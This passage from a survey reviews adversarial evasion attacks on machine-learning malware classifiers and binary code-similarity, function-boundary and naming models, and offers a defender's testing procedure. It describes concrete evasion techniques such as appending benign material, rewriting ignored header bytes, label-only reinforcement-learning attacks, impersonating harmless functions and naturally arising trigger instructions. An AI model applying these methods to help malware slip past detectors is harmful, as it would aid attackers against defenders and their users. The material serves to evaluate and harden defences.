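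### Models on expert features

The best-known expert features for Windows files come from EMBER, a public collection of malicious and benign programs, and describe each file with 2,381 numbers. According to *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), these include details of the imports, headers and sections, how often each byte value occurs, and how many strings contain things like web addresses.

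A boosted-tree model runs these numbers through many small trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file imports more than 40 functions, and then adds an amount to the score. Few features depend on whether a string or byte does anything when the program runs, so an attacker can change many of them by adding material to the file without altering the malicious code.

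Trees have no useful gradient. If a tree tests for more than 40 imports, going from 12 to 13 changes nothing, so the score is flat except for jumps at such thresholds. This stops only attacks that need a gradient. An attacker who sees scores can still search by trial and error. GAMMA, the attack in the 2020 paper, uses a genetic algorithm to choose which pieces of benign programs to copy into the malware. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring variants in each batch, then mixes and alters them to make the next. An attacker who can't query the trees can fool a substitute neural network, which does have a gradient, and hope that the same changes also fool the trees.

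In 2021, the security company Kaspersky tested how well such transfer works. Its researchers trained a neural network on about 300 million files, using expert features similar to those in its products. With the threshold set at one false alarm per 100,000 benign files, the network detected about 60% of malware. The researchers' attack could add sections and strings to a file but not remove anything. With full access to the network, the attack hid about 89% of the malware that the network had detected, so the network would then detect only about 7% of all malware (0.60 × 0.11).

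The researchers then attacked substitute networks with different designs and training files, and tried the same attacks on the original. These attacks took more steps but worked about as well, and sometimes better. The attacker still had to know how the product extracts features, which someone can learn by reverse engineering the software on a customer's machine. The test was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers adjusted feature values rather than building a working file for every sample. They kept the values within limits meant to match what added material could produce, and took a shortcut with the strings.

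Kaspersky also looked for a single addition that would hide many files at once. The best single section hid 17% of the files, and a small set of sections hid 25–30%. These figures matter more than the 89% for a criminal who wants one change to cover a whole campaign.

In 2019, researchers at the company Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's commercial antivirus, which used a neural network, relied too heavily on particular strings. They bypassed it with one change, appending text from a video game to malware, which an attacker with no skill could have copied. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product then missed almost 90% of 384 samples, including all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and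 the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%.

Within three days, Cylance shipped a fix that removed the features easiest to tamper with and added checks for manipulated features and for features with too much influence on the score. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, expected the fix to block those particular strings and make similar ones harder to find. It also thought an attacker could "almost certainly" still exploit the remaining features, because the weakness is common to machine-learning classifiers.

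### Models that read bytes, pictures and graphs

A byte-level network has no list of features for an attacker to recover, but it can be even easier to mislead. The standard example is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. It works in five steps, with the sizes as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) gives them:

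1. The network takes the first 2 megabytes of a file and fills up shorter files with a padding value.
2. It replaces each byte with eight numbers, which it learned during training.
3. It cuts the result into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter gives a high response to a pattern that training made it sensitive to.
4. For each filter, it keeps only the highest response anywhere in the file. This is called max pooling.
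5. The last layers combine the 128 responses into a probability that the file is malicious.

Max pooling helps explain why bytes that never execute can change the verdict. A much simpler network might have two filters, one for a pattern common in malware and one for a pattern common in benign programs. Its score is the first response minus the second, and a score above zero means "malicious". A malicious file has responses of 3 and 1, so its score is 2. The attacker adds a block of data that raises the second response to 4, and the score falls to −1. The malicious bytes remain in the file and still produce a response of 3. Windows never runs the added block, but the network processes it like any other part of the file.

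In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) showed that appending bytes to malware can help it evade MalConv. They trained a copy of the network on about half of a collection of 13,195 files, then used its gradient to choose bytes to append to 200 malicious files. With 10,000 added bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect, so the attack depended on knowing which patterns made the network more likely to classify a file as benign. They note that their small training set and shorter input may have made evasion easier. On the other hand, the end of the file is a poor place to attack, since the gradient was much larger near the beginning.

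To see how much the headers at the start of the file mattered, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, used a method called integrated gradients. For a file *x*, an empty file *x′* and a score *f*, the contribution of input *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

The method moves in small steps from the empty file to the real one and adds up how far each input pushes the score at each step. The contributions of all inputs sum to the difference between the two files' scores. In MalConv, the code section had a large influence, but the headers had more. Some of the influential bytes belonged to a header left over from DOS, a 1980s operating system, and modern Windows ignores most of that header. Demetrio and colleagues changed only those ignored bytes in 60 malicious files,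 and 52 of them evaded the network.

This attack required full access to the model, and a defender can undo it by replacing the old header with a standard one before classification. It therefore fails Pierazzi and colleagues' condition that a change should survive preprocessing. MalConv's reliance on irrelevant patterns is harder to fix, because the next one may not be somewhere the defender can simply overwrite.

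Some detectors turn the file into an image, with each byte as a shade of grey, and use a network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but a pixel in a program's image and the one below it come from bytes a whole row apart, which may be unrelated. Inserting a block of bytes near the start of the file also shifts everything after it.

A graph network analyses the program's control-flow graph or a graph of which functions call which. It describes each block of code or function with a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of its neighbours, then combines them all into one score. Adding bytes to the end of the file doesn't fool the network, because those bytes never enter the graph. But the graph depends on the disassembler's output, and packing hides most of the real program from the disassembler. An attacker with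 the source code can also rearrange functions and calls. He et al. report that recent attacks have broken the function-call features that many defences relied on to be robust.

Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations*, trained boosted trees and graph networks on the same Windows files. The trees did best in most of their tests, so the extra work of building graphs didn't always improve results. Before any model could score them, 19% of the 8,421 benign files and 23% of the 10,000 malicious ones failed at least one extraction step. Researchers can leave such files out, but a company has to decide whether to block them, send them to a person or let them through, which attackers will notice.

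### EXE-Bench

For years, nobody could say which of these families resisted attack best, because each research group used its own data, thresholds and attacks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 30 static models, all trained on the same 600,000 or so EMBER files, dated 2017 or earlier.

One model uses boosted trees on EMBER's expert features. Four networks (MalConv, AvastConv, NGramConv and BBDNN) take the file's bytes as input, and a fifth, ResNet18, takes the file as an image. The other 24 models are variants of the four byte-level networks designed to provide a robustness certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. Sixteen split the file into chunks and take a majority vote over them. The other eight vote over many copies of the file, each with random bytes deleted or masked.

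Ponte and colleagues set the thresholds of the first six models to give a false positive rate of 1%. They left the 24 certifiable models at a simple majority vote because moving the threshold could invalidate the certificates. The false positive rates of these 24 models therefore vary, which makes the comparison slightly less fair.

Each model receives four scores from 0 to 1, for accuracy at deployment, accuracy over time, speed and robustness. Accuracy at deployment is the F1 score on held-out EMBER files. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only if both are high. Accuracy over time is the average F1 on files from 2019 to early 2022, weighted by the number of files in each period. The speed score is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time per file in seconds on an ordinary processor.

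For the robustness tests, Ponte and colleagues took 5,000 unpacked files from the EMBER test set, which came from the period best covered by the models' training data. The weakest attack rewrote header bytes that Windows ignores. A stronger one inserted a few kilobytes of content, and GAMMA added data from benign programs, sometimes megabytes of it. Each attack used a genetic algorithm with up to 500 queries per file. The researchers also tested every altered file on all the other models.

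An attack's budget *ε* is the number of bytes it may insert, delete or replace. If *D* is the set of altered malicious files made within that budget, the detection rate at *ε* is the share that model *f* still flags:

DR_ε(*f*) = (number of files in *D* that *f* flags as malicious) / |*D*|

The robustness score is the area under the curve of this rate as the budget grows, divided by the largest budget:

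*R*(*f*) = (1/*ε*_max) ∫₀^ε_max DR_ε(*f*) d*ε*

Suppose a tester measures two imaginary detectors at budgets of up to 4 megabytes:

| Budget | 0 | 1 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Detector B | 100% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

If straight lines join the points, the area for A is 0.90 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.70 = 3.05. Dividing by 4 gives a robustness score of 0.76. For B, the area is 0.70 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.05, and the score is 0.26.

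A score like this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the tester later finds a 4-kilobyte edit that gets 70% of malware past A. Four kilobytes is a thousandth of the scale, so lowering the curve only at that point would reduce A's score by less than 0.001. But an attacker who can change 4 megabytes can also make the 4-kilobyte edit, so the tester should apply the 30% detection rate to all larger budgets, which lowers A's score to about 0.30.

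Ponte and colleagues report these results for the 30 models:

| Model or group | F1 at deployment | F1 over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, expert features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
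| AvastConv | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 16 certifiable, chunks vote | 0.91–0.96 | 0.45–0.66 | 0.11–0.58 | 0.65–0.99 | 0.56–0.80 |
| 8 certifiable, random copies vote | 0.27–0.98 | 0.40–0.63 | 0.04–0.62 | 0.01–0.19 | 0.19–0.56 |

Most of these models perform almost equally well when first deployed. MalConv and the tree-based models both start with an F1 of 0.99, but on later files MalConv falls to 0.52 and the trees to 0.78. The gap in robustness is wider, with MalConv at 0.18 and the trees at 0.80. ResNet18 fails even against the two weakest attacks.

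BBDNN is the exception among the networks, probably because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Much of what GAMMA adds lands beyond that point, where it can't affect the score. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. The 0.79 therefore partly reflects where these particular attacks put their bytes. BBDNN also can't detect anything malicious in the part of the file it doesn't read.

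All six certifiable variants of BBDNN scored between 0.45 and 0.62 for robustness, well below the plain version, and the certifiable variants of the other three networks scored at most 0.19. These models also had an easier test. They faced only files made to fool other models, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing. Ponte and colleagues suggest that GAMMA fills many chunks with benign material, and these chunks then outvote the malicious ones. A certificate covers only changes within its stated limit, and an attacker who adds megabytes can go far beyond it.

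Speed makes up a quarter of the overall score. Without it, the BBDNN variant that deletes random bytes rises from 22nd place to 4th, so a company that can wait a few seconds per file should calculate its own weighted average.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that models with expert features still outperform networks that learn from raw bytes. However, their benchmark, EXE-Bench, contains only one model with expert features, and its attacks rewrite bytes that Windows ignores or add new ones, without rebuilding the malicious code. Bettaieb and colleagues trained the same kind of trees on the same kind of features, used a different attack tool, and found them vulnerable to simple attacks. Retraining on the altered files could make results worse if the attack covered too few kinds of change. Kaspersky's network also used expert features, and an attacker with full access cut its detections by 89%.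 EXE-Bench supports choosing trees over MalConv, but its score of 0.80 may not hold against attacks it didn't include.

The benchmark also leaves out some newer designs. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the move away from convolutional networks and describes one design that uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Ponte and colleagues excluded transformers because training them needs too much memory. They cite earlier work in which such models detected about as much malware as MalConv-style networks but took nearly seven times as long per file as MalConv. They also left out graph networks, because packing and poor disassembly make the graphs unreliable, and adversarial training (training on altered malware), because it takes days or months.

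### Attacks that see only the label

The attacks in EXE-Bench make up to 500 queries and use the model's responses to decide what to try next. A criminal who buys a product may see only "blocked" or "allowed" and may not want to query it so often. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker limited to labels and 20 queries per sample.

The researchers used Android apps, for which better dated data is available. Their collection has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The targets were seven detectors, including a linear model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and several neural networks. They trained each detector on three feature sets, with 379, 10,000 and 11,912 entries.

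REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It trains against a substitute detector that was trained on different apps from the target's. At each step it either adds a piece of code taken from a benign app or submits the altered malware for a verdict. It earns a large reward for a benign verdict and loses a point for every addition and every failed submission, so it learns to evade detection with few additions and failed submissions. It then applies the same strategy to new malware and a target it has never seen.

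The researchers tested all 1,764 pairings of 42 substitutes and 42 targets. On average, REPLICANT succeeded on 78.8% of samples within a limit of 20 queries, and used 7.4 queries. Three earlier attacks, limited to the same information, succeeded on 56.6% to 65.2%. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, REPLICANT's success rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. In this setting it evaded the random forest 93.3% of the time, so the forest's lack of a gradient gave it little protection.

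The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time even when the substitute differed from the target in design, features and training year. Submitting apps that had already evaded the substitute, without adapting them to the target's labels, worked only 41.3% of the time. A defender who tests a product with a fixed set of samples may therefore badly underestimate an attacker who gets even a few labels back.

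The control experiment is the most informative part for judging attackers with few resources. An agent that picked its additions at random from the same stock of benign code, and chose its submissions at random, still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Most of the attack's power therefore comes from having suitable code to add. Kolosnjaji and colleagues' random bytes had almost no effect on MalConv, but those bytes had no connection to benign software, unlike the code in REPLICANT's stock, which all came from benign apps.

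The 78.8% may not hold for real apps, because McFadden and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change the features instead of building and running every altered app. They also tested only malware that all the detectors had caught beforehand. Detectors often miss malware from the year after their training even without an attack, so the share that gets through in practice could be higher.

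McFadden and colleagues then used the attack to harden the detectors. Over 15 rounds, they gave REPLICANT full access to a detector, collected the altered malware that evaded it, added it to the training data and retrained the detector. Afterwards, REPLICANT with full access succeeded only 9.9% of the time, and a different attack, based on the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, succeeded 16.3% of the time. When the researchers trained the detectors on this second attack instead, it still succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT 62.4%. Training on REPLICANT probably helped more because it tries many different routes as it learns, whereas the other attack keeps reusing a few strong additions.

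The hardened detectors were less accurate at first, with an average F1 of 74.8% in the first month, down from 80.4%. An attacker who finds new benign code to copy can also undo most of the benefit of hardening. In one experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using half of the available pieces of benign code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with that half, but 91.3% of the time with all of them.

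Defenders also have to keep up with ordinary changes in malware. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years after training. Each month, they updated some of them by labelling the 400 apps that each detector classified with the least confidence and adding those apps to its training data.

| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Attack success, full access | Attack success, labels only |
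|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, with new attacks in every update | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates undid some of the hardening, but adding fresh attacks to each update prevented this. The results in the last row look almost too good because the attacker's strategy stayed fixed from the original training period and never adapted to the hardened detector. A patient criminal would adapt, and the 91.3% from the experiment with new code is a better indication of what could happen then.

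### Models that use sandbox logs

Adding unused bytes to a file doesn't change what the program does, so a model that classifies programs by their behaviour should resist most attacks on static models. Such a model commonly treats a log of the program's actions as text, with each action, such as opening a file or starting a process, as a word. It then uses a neural network that can learn from the order of the words.

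In published tests, these models detect about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, checked whether this holds on customers' computers, using about a million behaviour logs that a security company had recorded there from 26,000 programs. Models trained on sandbox logs detected only about 17% of the malware on these computers at the same false positive rate. Training on logs from customers' computers raised this to about 49%.

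Part of the drop occurs because signatures and static classifiers settle the easy cases before programs reach the model. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted their sandbox test to reflect this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. The rest occurs because related malware produces nearly identical logs in a sandbox, while the same program can behave quite differently on two customers' machines.

The models also learned to treat short logs as a sign of malware, because much malware stops early when it detects a sandbox. On a real machine, the same program keeps running and leaves a longer log, so the models can't rely on this clue. Training them to give consistent answers for different logs of the same program helped only a little, raising detection from 17% to 22% in one case and from 49% to 52% in another.

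None of these programs had to target the model to evade it. An attacker who does target it has to change what the program does, for example by adding harmless actions, without breaking the attack. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied the design of a model that classifies dynamic analysis reports in a widely used commercial antivirus product. They found it vulnerable to evasion and to false clues in the training data. Bettaieb and colleagues report that repeated retraining on altered samples eventually brought the attack's success rate to 0% in that line of work. Given REPLICANT's results with new code, this 0% should be taken to apply only to the kinds of change in the training set.

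Less is known about how sandbox models age. Kaya's logs cover six months, which the researchers consider too short to show much change, and EXE-Bench includes no sandbox models. A buyer shouldn't assume that behaviour changes more slowly than files just because it seems more fundamental.

### A test procedure

A defender can combine the better parts of these studies into the test below, which works for any classifier that returns a score or a label. How much access the test team receives depends on which of the three adversaries from the previous section it is simulating.

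1. **Set the threshold and leave it alone.** Choose a false positive rate that the analysts can cope with, and set the threshold using benign files like the organisation's own. The sample has to be large enough. Among 10,000 benign files, a true rate of 1% gives about 100 false alarms, and chance alone can easily move that to 80 or 120. For a rate of one in 100,000, like Kaspersky's, even a test with no false alarms needs about 300,000 benign files to support the claim with 95% confidence.

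2. **Test on later files.** Train on files that somebody first saw before a certain date, then measure detection and false positives separately for several later periods. Don't rely on build dates where a better record exists, since malware authors can forge them. Ponte and colleagues had to use build dates because VirusTotal's records for their files were incomplete. If the classifier will run after other filters, test it on the files those filters leave undecided. For a behaviour model, use logs from the kind of machine on which it will run.

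3. **Use attacks of different kinds.** Include changes to bytes that Windows ignores, added material from benign programs, packing, and code that someone has rebuilt from source. For a behaviour model, include changes in what the program does. Add a control that makes random choices from the same set of changes. If random choices do nearly as well as the clever attack, even a careless attacker is a threat. Keep at least one kind of attack out of the training data, because success against familiar attacks reveals little about new ones.

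4. **Check that the altered malware still works.** Run the original twice in a sandbox to learn how much its behaviour varies by itself, then run the altered version. Compare the actions that matter for its purpose, such as contacting its server and carrying out commands. Remove broken samples from the results and report how many there were. If the attack only computed new feature values, build at least a random selection of the files before trusting its success rate.

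5. **Raise the budgets step by step.** Vary the number of changed bytes and the number of queries separately, starting from zero. For the bytes, use small steps at the low end, where a single area score is almost blind. At each budget, record the lowest detection rate that any attack has achieved with that budget or less. Report the whole curve.

6. **Count all the malware.** Include the files that the classifier failed to process, and treat them as missed if the product would let them through. Report detection before and after the attack as shares of all malicious files, next to the attack success rate. Suppose one classifier detects 95% of malware and an attack hides 60% of those files, while another detects 60% and the attack hides 40%. The second has the better attack success rate, but it ends up detecting 36% of malware and the first 38%.

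## Testing code-similarity search and models that recover functions, names and authors

A malware classifier labels a whole file, but most of the tools analysts use next work on one function at a time. Code-similarity models search for known functions that resemble a new one. Other models estimate where each function begins, what its programmer called it and who that programmer was. An attacker who causes these tools to make errors can lead the analyst to investigate the wrong malware family or overlook the function that matters, even if the classifier labels the file correctly.

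### From a function to a vector

Compilers turn the same source code into very different machine code, depending on their version and settings. Researchers therefore train similarity models on many compiled versions of each function, hoping the models will also recognise versions they have never seen. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) compiled every training function in 40 ways.

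The models differ in what they take from a function. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, describe four of them:

- SAFE is a sequence model. It turns each instruction into a vector, processes these vectors in order with a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step), and combines the results, giving some instructions more weight than others.
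- jTrans is a transformer. It splits each instruction into an operation and its operands, and learns how these tokens relate to each other across the function.
- Gemini is a graph model. It describes each block of the control-flow graph with eight numbers, such as how many arithmetic instructions the block contains, and a network combines the blocks along the graph's connections.
- GMN also uses the graph, but it compares two functions at a time and passes information between them. Its vector for a function depends on the other function, so nobody can compute it in advance.

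With the other three designs, the software computes a vector for each function in the database only once. It then compares each new function with all the stored vectors by cosine similarity and lists the closest matches, often the top ten.

Suppose a model represents each function as a vector of two numbers, and the database holds four functions. An analyst searches for a function from a new sample, and its vector is (3, 4). The best match is the command decoder of a known backdoor, which has the vector (5, 12). Their similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or 0.97. The attacker then rewrites the new sample's function so that it does the same work but its vector becomes (24, 7).

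| Stored function | Vector | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command decoder of a known backdoor | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Checksum routine | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Text parser | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Image scaler | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The decoder drops from first place to fourth, so it disappears from the list if the tool shows only the top three matches. The analyst then doesn't see the link to the earlier backdoor, or the family name and notes that colleagues stored with it. The three matches shown are all harmless functions, including a text parser with a score of 0.99, so the analyst may well take the queried function for library code and skip it.

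An attacker who only wants to hide a function needs the decoder to leave the list, and it doesn't matter which functions replace it. Impersonation, making the function resemble a particular harmless one, is harder because the vector has to move to one particular place. Let *f* be the original function, *f′* the altered one, *g* the harmless target and *s* the model's similarity score. Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, define the two goals as

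hiding: *s*(*f*, *f′*) ≤ *τ*₁  impersonation: *s*(*f′*, *g*) ≥ *τ*₂

where *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are thresholds that the attacker chooses. In the literature these are "untargeted" and "targeted" attacks.

### Attackers who can see the scores

The early attacks added instructions and used the model's output to decide which ones to keep. *FuncFooler* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) attacked SAFE, jTrans and Asm2Vec, which learns from random walks through the control-flow graph. The attacker could query each model but knew nothing about its design. The software copied in instructions from functions that the model scored as very different, then added code to cancel their side effects, leaving the graph unchanged. All three models' accuracy fell below 5%, although the attack altered less than 13% of the instructions and slowed the programs by less than 1%.

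A year later, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues added code that never runs to functions, and measured hiding and impersonation separately. With the best attack against each model, they hid 54% of functions from Gemini, 94% from GMN and 91% from SAFE. Impersonation succeeded 37% of the time against Gemini, 60% against GMN and 83% against SAFE.

Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024) extended this to eight models in *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*. Their attacker could make unlimited queries but saw only similarity scores. The database held four versions of each function. A hiding attack earned a quarter of a point for each version it moved out of the top ten results, and an impersonation attack earned the same for each version it moved in. In a pool of 128 stored functions, hiding scored 96% and impersonation 57%. In a pool of 512, hiding rose to 98% and impersonation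 fell to 34%. More functions compete for the top ten in a larger pool, which makes hiding easier and impersonation harder.

The attacks made large changes to the functions, which averaged about 100 instructions. On three of the models, a successful hiding attack added about 206 more. When the researchers penalised size, the additions fell to about 32 instructions and the attack's score fell from 96% to 77%. A heavier penalty reduced the additions to 20 instructions and the score to 25%. A tester who allows only small edits will therefore overestimate how well the model resists attack, since malware authors have little reason to keep their functions short.

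Random changes scored 50% at hiding functions but only 8% at impersonation, which takes more work. Changes made to hide a function from one model also hid it from the other models, with an average score of 62%. So an attacker who copies a published trick has a good chance of hiding a function, even without querying the analyst's tool.

Chen and colleagues tried to make impersonation more efficient by choosing better places to edit. Their attacker knows which features the model uses and what type of network it is, and can query it freely. The attack finds the most influential instructions using explainers, which are programs that estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In a pool of 128, it brought at least one of four versions of the target into jTrans's top five for 91% of functions, compared with 82% for the 2024 attack.

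Before any edits, at least one version was already in the top five for 49% of the functions. For GMN, the share rose only from 65% to 79%. In a pool of 512, it rose from 12% to 54% for jTrans and from 16% to 24% for GMN. The attack brought all four versions into the top five for 15% of functions with SAFE in the smaller pool, and for at most 4% with the other models. The explainers found good places to edit up to 13 times as fast, but made the whole attack at most about 10% faster.

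### Impersonation without queries

All these attackers needed some output from the model. Kelpie, an attack that Sauger and colleagues described in May 2026, uses no model output, only the source code of the function to disguise and of the harmless target function. It first adds branches and loops that never run, to make the function's control-flow graph match the target's. Then it inserts instructions that don't affect the result, so that each block's mix of instructions resembles that of the corresponding block in the target.

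The researchers tested about 10,000 altered functions on eight models. An attack succeeded only if the model matched the altered function to the target and no longer matched it to the original. On average, Kelpie succeeded 40% of the time on pairs of functions and 42% of the time in searches with a top-ten list. Changing only the graph rarely produced a match with the target. Only inserting instructions stopped most models from recognising the function but rarely made it resemble the target. Ordinary obfuscation with the tool OLLVM also made functions harder to recognise but almost never produced a match with the target.

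Sauger and colleagues also split five keyloggers (programs that record keystrokes) and five wipers (programs that destroy data) into pieces, and used these to replace functions in the network scanner Masscan and the database Redis. When the researchers counted a match anywhere in the top ten, more than 80% of the disguises worked against nearly all the models. When they counted only the top three, HermesSim resisted, and so did Trex to some extent. The demonstration was small, and the researchers say that the functions they used make no system calls, the requests through which a program reaches files and the network. Real malware depends on these calls, which could help a model recognise it.

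### Graphs, sequences and transformers

The two largest tests measured impersonation rates for twelve models. The rates cannot be compared across columns because the tests used different attacks, pools and definitions of success.

| Model | Main input | Capozzi and colleagues, scores visible | Sauger and colleagues, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Graph of code blocks | 48% | not tested |
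| GMN | Graph of code blocks | 65% | 39% |
| GGSNN | Graph of code blocks | not tested | 43% |
| SAFE | Instruction sequence | 65% | not tested |
| Asm2Vec | Sequences from walks through the graph | not tested | 46% |
| jTrans | Instructions and jumps, with a transformer | 45% | 44% |
| CLAP | As jTrans, trained with descriptions of source code | not tested | 28% |
| Trex | Instructions, with a transformer trained on short executions | 55% | 57% |
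| PalmTree | Instructions, with a transformer | 64% | not tested |
| BinFinder | Instructions in a simplified language, and constants | 89% | not tested |
| Zeek | Short chains of dependent operations | 26% | 65% |
| HermesSim | Graph of data flow and control flow | not tested | 18% |

Whether a model is a graph network or a transformer is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Transformers range from 28% to 57% in the last column. The attacker's access can matter more. Zeek was the hardest model to steer for an attacker who could see scores, but Kelpie fooled Zeek more often than it fooled any other model in the search test. This may be because the 2024 attack built its disguise step by step from Zeek's responses, while Kelpie copied its patterns from a real function. The two groups also trained their models on different code, so the cause remains uncertain.

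HermesSim has the lowest rate in the table, and Sauger and colleagues call it the most resilient. That is true for impersonation, since it rarely mistook the altered function for the target. But after the attack, the original function appeared in its top ten results in only 15% of searches, compared with 82% when only the compiler's optimisation level had changed. An analyst looking for known malware would usually have missed the altered function.

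Studies also seem to disagree about control-flow graphs. *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection* finds that models depend heavily on them and that manipulating the graph can reverse the results of 11 models, but Kelpie's graph changes alone made few functions resemble their target. Both can be true, since an attacker can make a function look unlike its original without making it resemble a chosen target. The effect also varies by model. Graph changes alone hardly affected HermesSim and Trex, but were enough for impersonation in 35% of searches with GGSNN.

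Good accuracy on unaltered code didn't predict robustness either. In the 2024 test, GMN, SAFE and Trex were among the best at finding unaltered functions but among the worst at finding functions an attacker had tried to hide.

### Finding where functions begin

Most of these experiments gave the model a complete function. In practice, a function-boundary tool has to find the function first. A learned tool may use the surrounding bytes to classify each byte as a function start or not. DeepDi, a commercial disassembler, instead decodes an instruction at every possible position and uses a graph network to identify the real instructions.

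Very few bytes start a function, so accuracy is a poor measure of tools that detect function starts. *Padding Matters* (Springer, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 24-byte file with two function starts. A tool that finds one of them and reports one false start classifies 22 bytes correctly, so its accuracy is 92%, but its F1 is only 50%.

Springer and colleagues tested three learned tools and five conventional ones on Windows builds of the Chromium browser and the Conti ransomware, together containing more than a million functions. On 64-bit Chromium, IDA Pro had the highest F1, at 98%, followed by the learned tool DeepDi at 97%. The researchers then changed the padding, the filler bytes that compilers leave between functions. This normally doesn't affect what a program does, but it lowered the learned tools' F1 by 30 to 70 percentage points, apparently because they had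 learned to recognise the filler that usually comes before a function. DeepDi was the least sensitive of the three.

Conventional tools were also affected. Nucleus, which uses the control-flow graph, did much worse, and only one of the eight tools, rev.ng, was unaffected. *Disa* (2025) introduces a learned disassembler that does better than earlier learned tools on code designed to misalign a disassembler with the real instructions. This technique differs from changing the padding, so a buyer should test tools against both.

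### Trigger patterns that nobody planted

An attacker with a copy of a model can go beyond random padding and search for the patterns that mislead it most. *PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) searched for short patterns that each cause a model to make mistakes on many different functions. Such a pattern works like a backdoor, but it arises from normal training on ordinary code, so checking the training data for tampering would not reveal it.

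The search works in three steps:

1. PELICAN uses the model's gradient to find influential instructions, choosing only from a dictionary of 119,640 real instruction forms so that the result is valid code. This takes about half an hour per model.
2. It runs parts of the program to record how the code changes registers and memory.
3. A solver looks for a replacement that makes the same changes but includes a trigger instruction.

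The trigger therefore becomes part of the program's working code. In a test on standard benchmark programs, between 87% and 99.8% of the trigger instructions ran, depending on the model, so deleting code that never runs would leave most of them in place. All the altered programs passed the functional tests when the researchers had the source code, and 93% passed when they had only the compiled file.

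Researchers attacked 15 models that find function boundaries, recover argument types, predict names, identify the compiler or compare functions. Adding one instruction to a function made the models wrong on an average of 64% of the cases they had previously got right. Three instructions raised this to 86%, and seven to 95%. For the boundary models, the triggers were bytes that never run, so removing or standardising those bytes is a more promising defence there.

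The triggers come from habits of the compiler. A compiler often copies a function's third argument into a register that other functions must leave intact. The same copy instruction is therefore common in functions whose third argument is an integer, and a model can learn to use the instruction as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

*R* = (share of functions in the class that contain the trigger) / (share of other functions that contain it)

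If an instruction appears in 60 of the 200 functions in a class and 8 of the 800 others, the shares are 30% and 1%, so *R* is 30. In the six models they examined, attacks tended to succeed more often on classes with a higher *R*. A defender who has the training data can use this ratio to look for likely triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of weakness in language models for code.

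An attacker doesn't necessarily need the target model. Zhang and colleagues derived a three-byte trigger from XDA, a published model, and placed it before each function in programs they gave to DeepDi. DeepDi's average F1 fell from 92% to 17%. DeepDi had been the least sensitive of the learned tools to random padding, so a test with random changes can miss a serious weakness. Its developers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on it. The researchers also attacked BinaryAI, a commercial service for finding copied code, and its developers later said that a new architecture had fixed the issue.

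### Wrong names, wrong types and wrong authors

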